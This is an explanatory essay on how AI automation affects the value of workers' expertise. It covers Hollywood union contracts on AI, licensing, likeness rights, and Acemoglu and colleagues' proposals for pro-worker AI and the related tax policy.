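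*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that a shortage of experts can arise even if every market works perfectly, so a shortage doesn't prove that firms are behaving inefficiently. Suppose a career pays 40 early on and 60 later, and automation that barely saves any money changes this to 38 and 62. For a young person who values later pay at half its amount, the career's worth falls from 70 to 69. Some young people therefore choose other work, and output eventually falls because they would have produced more over a lifetime in the career they avoided. If automation saves a lot of money, the direct gain outweighs this loss.

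American data on robots fit the theory. Industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks lost more jobs, their workforces grew older, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. But people who are already senior gain from such automation, so any policy that prevents the fall in output would leave some workers worse off.

Someone has to pay for the training. Garicano notes that Singapore refunds firms up to 90% of wage costs when they provide certified training, and suggests that competitors could share the expense through a joint scheme. Universities could also teach more of what juniors used to learn at work, which would move the cost to students and taxpayers.

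### Keeping newcomers out

Workers can stop a skill from getting cheap by limiting who may use it. Such limits may have helped pharmacists, whose pay rose even as they became interchangeable.

In the boat inspection example, if a licence had kept the mechanics out after the crack scanner arrived, the ten inspectors would together have earned 1,460 a day more than without it. But the twenty mechanics would have earned 1,600 less, and boat owners would have paid 260 for an inspection instead of 150.

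Nurse practitioners can handle many diagnoses and treatments, but the American Medical Association has for decades opposed letting them do more of doctors' work. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites this case and research that generally finds licensing raises prices and has mixed effects, at best, on quality. A licence also doesn't guarantee work. If AI lets one doctor see twice as many patients, hospitals may need fewer doctors even though nobody else can legally do the job.

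### Bargaining over how studios use AI

Hollywood's screenwriters welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that word processors saved typing, while AI could replace the storytelling that studios pay writers for.

The screenwriters' union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), won rules on the use of AI rather than a ban. Under the 2023 agreement, writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to. It must also tell writers if any material it gives them was generated by AI (WGA, 2023). AI-generated text doesn't count as source material and can't reduce a writer's credit.

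The rule on credit protects income as well as status. Writers receive further payments, called residuals, when a programme is rerun or streamed. WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that a television writer whose episode is based on source material has typically received about two-thirds of the full residual. Without the rule, a studio might have generated a rough story with AI, called it source material and paid the writer less for much the same work.

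Members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) approved a four-year contract renewal in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456. In its summary, the WGA says the new contract keeps all the earlier AI protections and requires companies to notify the union if they license scripts for training a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment, but the WGA doesn't mention a right to receive it. The main aim of the deal was to rescue the writers' health fund, which will get at least $321 million in extra contributions. Most minimum rates rise by only 1.5% in the first year.

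Actors also faced competition from "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that don't copy a particular person. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that 91.42% of voting members approved the union's new film and television contract in June. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, producers state in the contract that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless this brings "significant additional value".

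The contract doesn't define that phrase. But a producer has to show that the synthetic performer adds value compared with both a union actor and a digital copy of one, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages above what a human actor would have earned. So a studio that replaces an actor only to save money risks paying more than the actor's fee.

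These agreements set terms for people who get hired but can't make studios hire more people. *Scarcity doesn't pay*, a Tight Margins newsletter, calculates that about a quarter fewer screenwriters were working in 2024 than in 2022, although their total earnings had recovered to $1.5 billion. The union blames the drop on a general contraction of the industry. Higher minimum pay could also make studios slightly less willing to hire new writers, and the agreements don't cover every production.

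### Selling permission to copy

If a company needs permission to copy someone's work, voice or face, that person can refuse or name a price. The 2025 contracts for American commercials require at least 48 hours' notice before a job that involves making or using an actor's digital replica, with a shorter period for late bookings. An actor can agree in advance to future commercials that use the replica, but only if the producer gives a reasonably specific description of them, according to DLA Piper (2025).

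Writers have tried to withhold material too. The WGA's *Know Your Rights* tells members to refuse if a company asks to use AI to transcribe a pitch. A transcript would give the company a detailed record of the writer's ideas even if it didn't hire them.

A payment may not replace the income that copying takes away. A one-off fee, like the lawyer's fee for writing an AI company's marking criteria, doesn't grow with use. A royalty would, but one lawyer can't demand a high one if the company can buy similar criteria from hundreds of others. Likeness rights also don't help actors when a company creates a synthetic performer without copying anyone's face, which helps explain why actors wanted a separate rule about synthetic performers.

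Acemoglu and colleagues want the law to give workers more control over their expertise, including when employers train AI on their staff's performance. Paying workers for this use would give them a reason to keep developing skills that AI can copy. It would also make AI more expensive to build, which would be harder on new competitors than on large companies and would probably raise prices for customers.

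### Keeping the customer or the last scarce task

A worker who deals directly with customers can adopt a cheap tool and keep some of the saving. Waymo's plan to leave Uber and take bookings through its own app shows how valuable direct access to customers is, but a single driver has much less to offer passengers than a fleet does. Pharmacists had a similar advantage when they owned their shops, but they lost it as chains took over. Customers benefit when they can change supplier easily, so a worker's hold over them may come at their expense.

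A job that combines several tasks is also harder to make cheap. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* describes a talk in which Garicano imagined a historian who specialised in a single day, 13 May 1775. The historian would spend so much time coordinating with the specialists in 12 May and 14 May that the arrangement would be useless. Similar coordination problems keep unrelated tasks together in one job. But coordinating with AI takes very little effort, so a firm may hand it one task after another until the worker has hardly any skilled work left.

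Workers do best if the task left to them is the hard one. Garicano expects people who can recognise AI's mistakes to supervise much more work than before, while those who can't will compete with it. Learning the hard task doesn't guarantee a job, though, because workers can't choose how many people an employer will need to do it. Accounting clerks kept the hard tasks and their average pay rose, but the number of jobs fell.

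### Tools that make expertise more valuable

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the choice of technology matters more than protecting existing jobs. They consider a tool "pro-worker" if it makes people's skill and expertise more useful rather than less necessary. They divide technological change into five categories, shown here with examples mostly from electrical work.

| Category | Example | Value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
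|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | The electric stripper gets lighter and faster | Could rise or fall | Unclear |
| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Falls | No |
| Creating new tasks | Buildings need fibre-optic networks | Rises | Yes |
| Levelling expertise | A fingertip sensor lets a technician measure blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Unclear |

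Faster tools have an unclear effect because customers may not buy enough extra work to make up for the lower price of each job.

Acemoglu and colleagues also imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics, who need training and certification and earn a median of $79,000. A system that tells an untrained person which screws to turn would make the mechanics' knowledge nearly worthless. A system that helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults would extend their knowledge, but it would also help beginners compete with experienced staff. A simulator that teaches mechanics to repair spacecraft clearly passes the test, since almost nobody does that job yet, but Acemoglu and colleagues concede that such a case may be rare.

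They think companies invest too little in such tools. Some managers choose automation to weaken a union or to stop workers from sharing in high profits. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn rents. A firm may even choose a less productive method if its owners' gain exceeds the lost output, as in Stole and Zwiebel's example. Developers build what these customers want, and many developers hope to make machines that outperform people at everything.

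Four of the nine policies discussed involve deciding which AI projects deserve public support. Governments could use their spending on health and education to encourage suitable tools. In America, public insurance paid 43% of the $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, so it could influence what hospitals buy. Governments could also hire more AI experts, fund research into how people and AI work together, and offer prizes.

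The other five change general rules. Governments could tax hiring and investment in software more equally, enforce competition law against dominant AI firms, give workers a say in how employers use AI, protect their rights to their expertise, and loosen licensing. The last two could conflict, because stronger rights protect established experts while looser licensing lets other people compete with them.

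### Can governments pick the right tools?

Officials would often have to judge a tool before anyone knew how employers would use it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work with the app Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers. They guess that both use much the same technology, but the assistant is meant to give workers more independence, while the app seems designed to control them. They can't predict which use will become more common, or whether employers would find the cleaners' assistant more profitable as a way to monitor staff.

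Even tools already in use are hard to classify. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers reportedly halved the time needed to write maintenance reports, but there are no data on its effect on pay. Sometimes the effect on workers can be measured more clearly after a tool is introduced. A Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that let drivers with hearing impairments communicate with customers by text, and the gap in customer reviews between them and other drivers disappeared. A government could pay firms once they had achieved measured results like this one, but the firms would have to bear the early risk.

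Competitions might also show which tools work, but most entrants would fail. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that the failure of so many publicly funded firms would be politically acceptable in the United States.

Afrouzi and colleagues show that taxing AI in general could backfire, because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new work. In their model, the best policy taxes profits from automating existing tasks and subsidises spending on new ones at the same rate. A tax office would struggle to separate the two if a law firm used one AI system for both, a problem that a general tax would avoid.

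Equalising the taxes on labour and software would be easier for officials, since they wouldn't have to know what any tool does. But firms might still buy tools that don't create new expertise. The whole approach also depends on people being better than AI at some of the new tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they doubted AI would soon outperform people at most work. If it does, firms could give the new tasks to AI as well.

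Another objection is that customers can benefit when workers' skills become cheaper. Ride-hailing apps fail the pro-worker test because they lowered the market value of taxi drivers' knowledge, but they also helped passengers and gave many people new work. A tool that lets anyone write a sound will might lower lawyers' fees, but its main users could be people who would otherwise have no will. Keeping legal skill expensive would protect lawyers at the expense of clients who often earn much less than lawyers do.

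Acemoglu and colleagues accept that automation can make useful services cheaper, and their proposal to loosen licensing would make some expertise less scarce. A nurse practitioner who used AI to make routine diagnoses in place of a doctor could earn more and still charge patients less than the doctor would. Doctors who moved to harder cases might keep their pay, but those who depended on routine cases would probably lose income.
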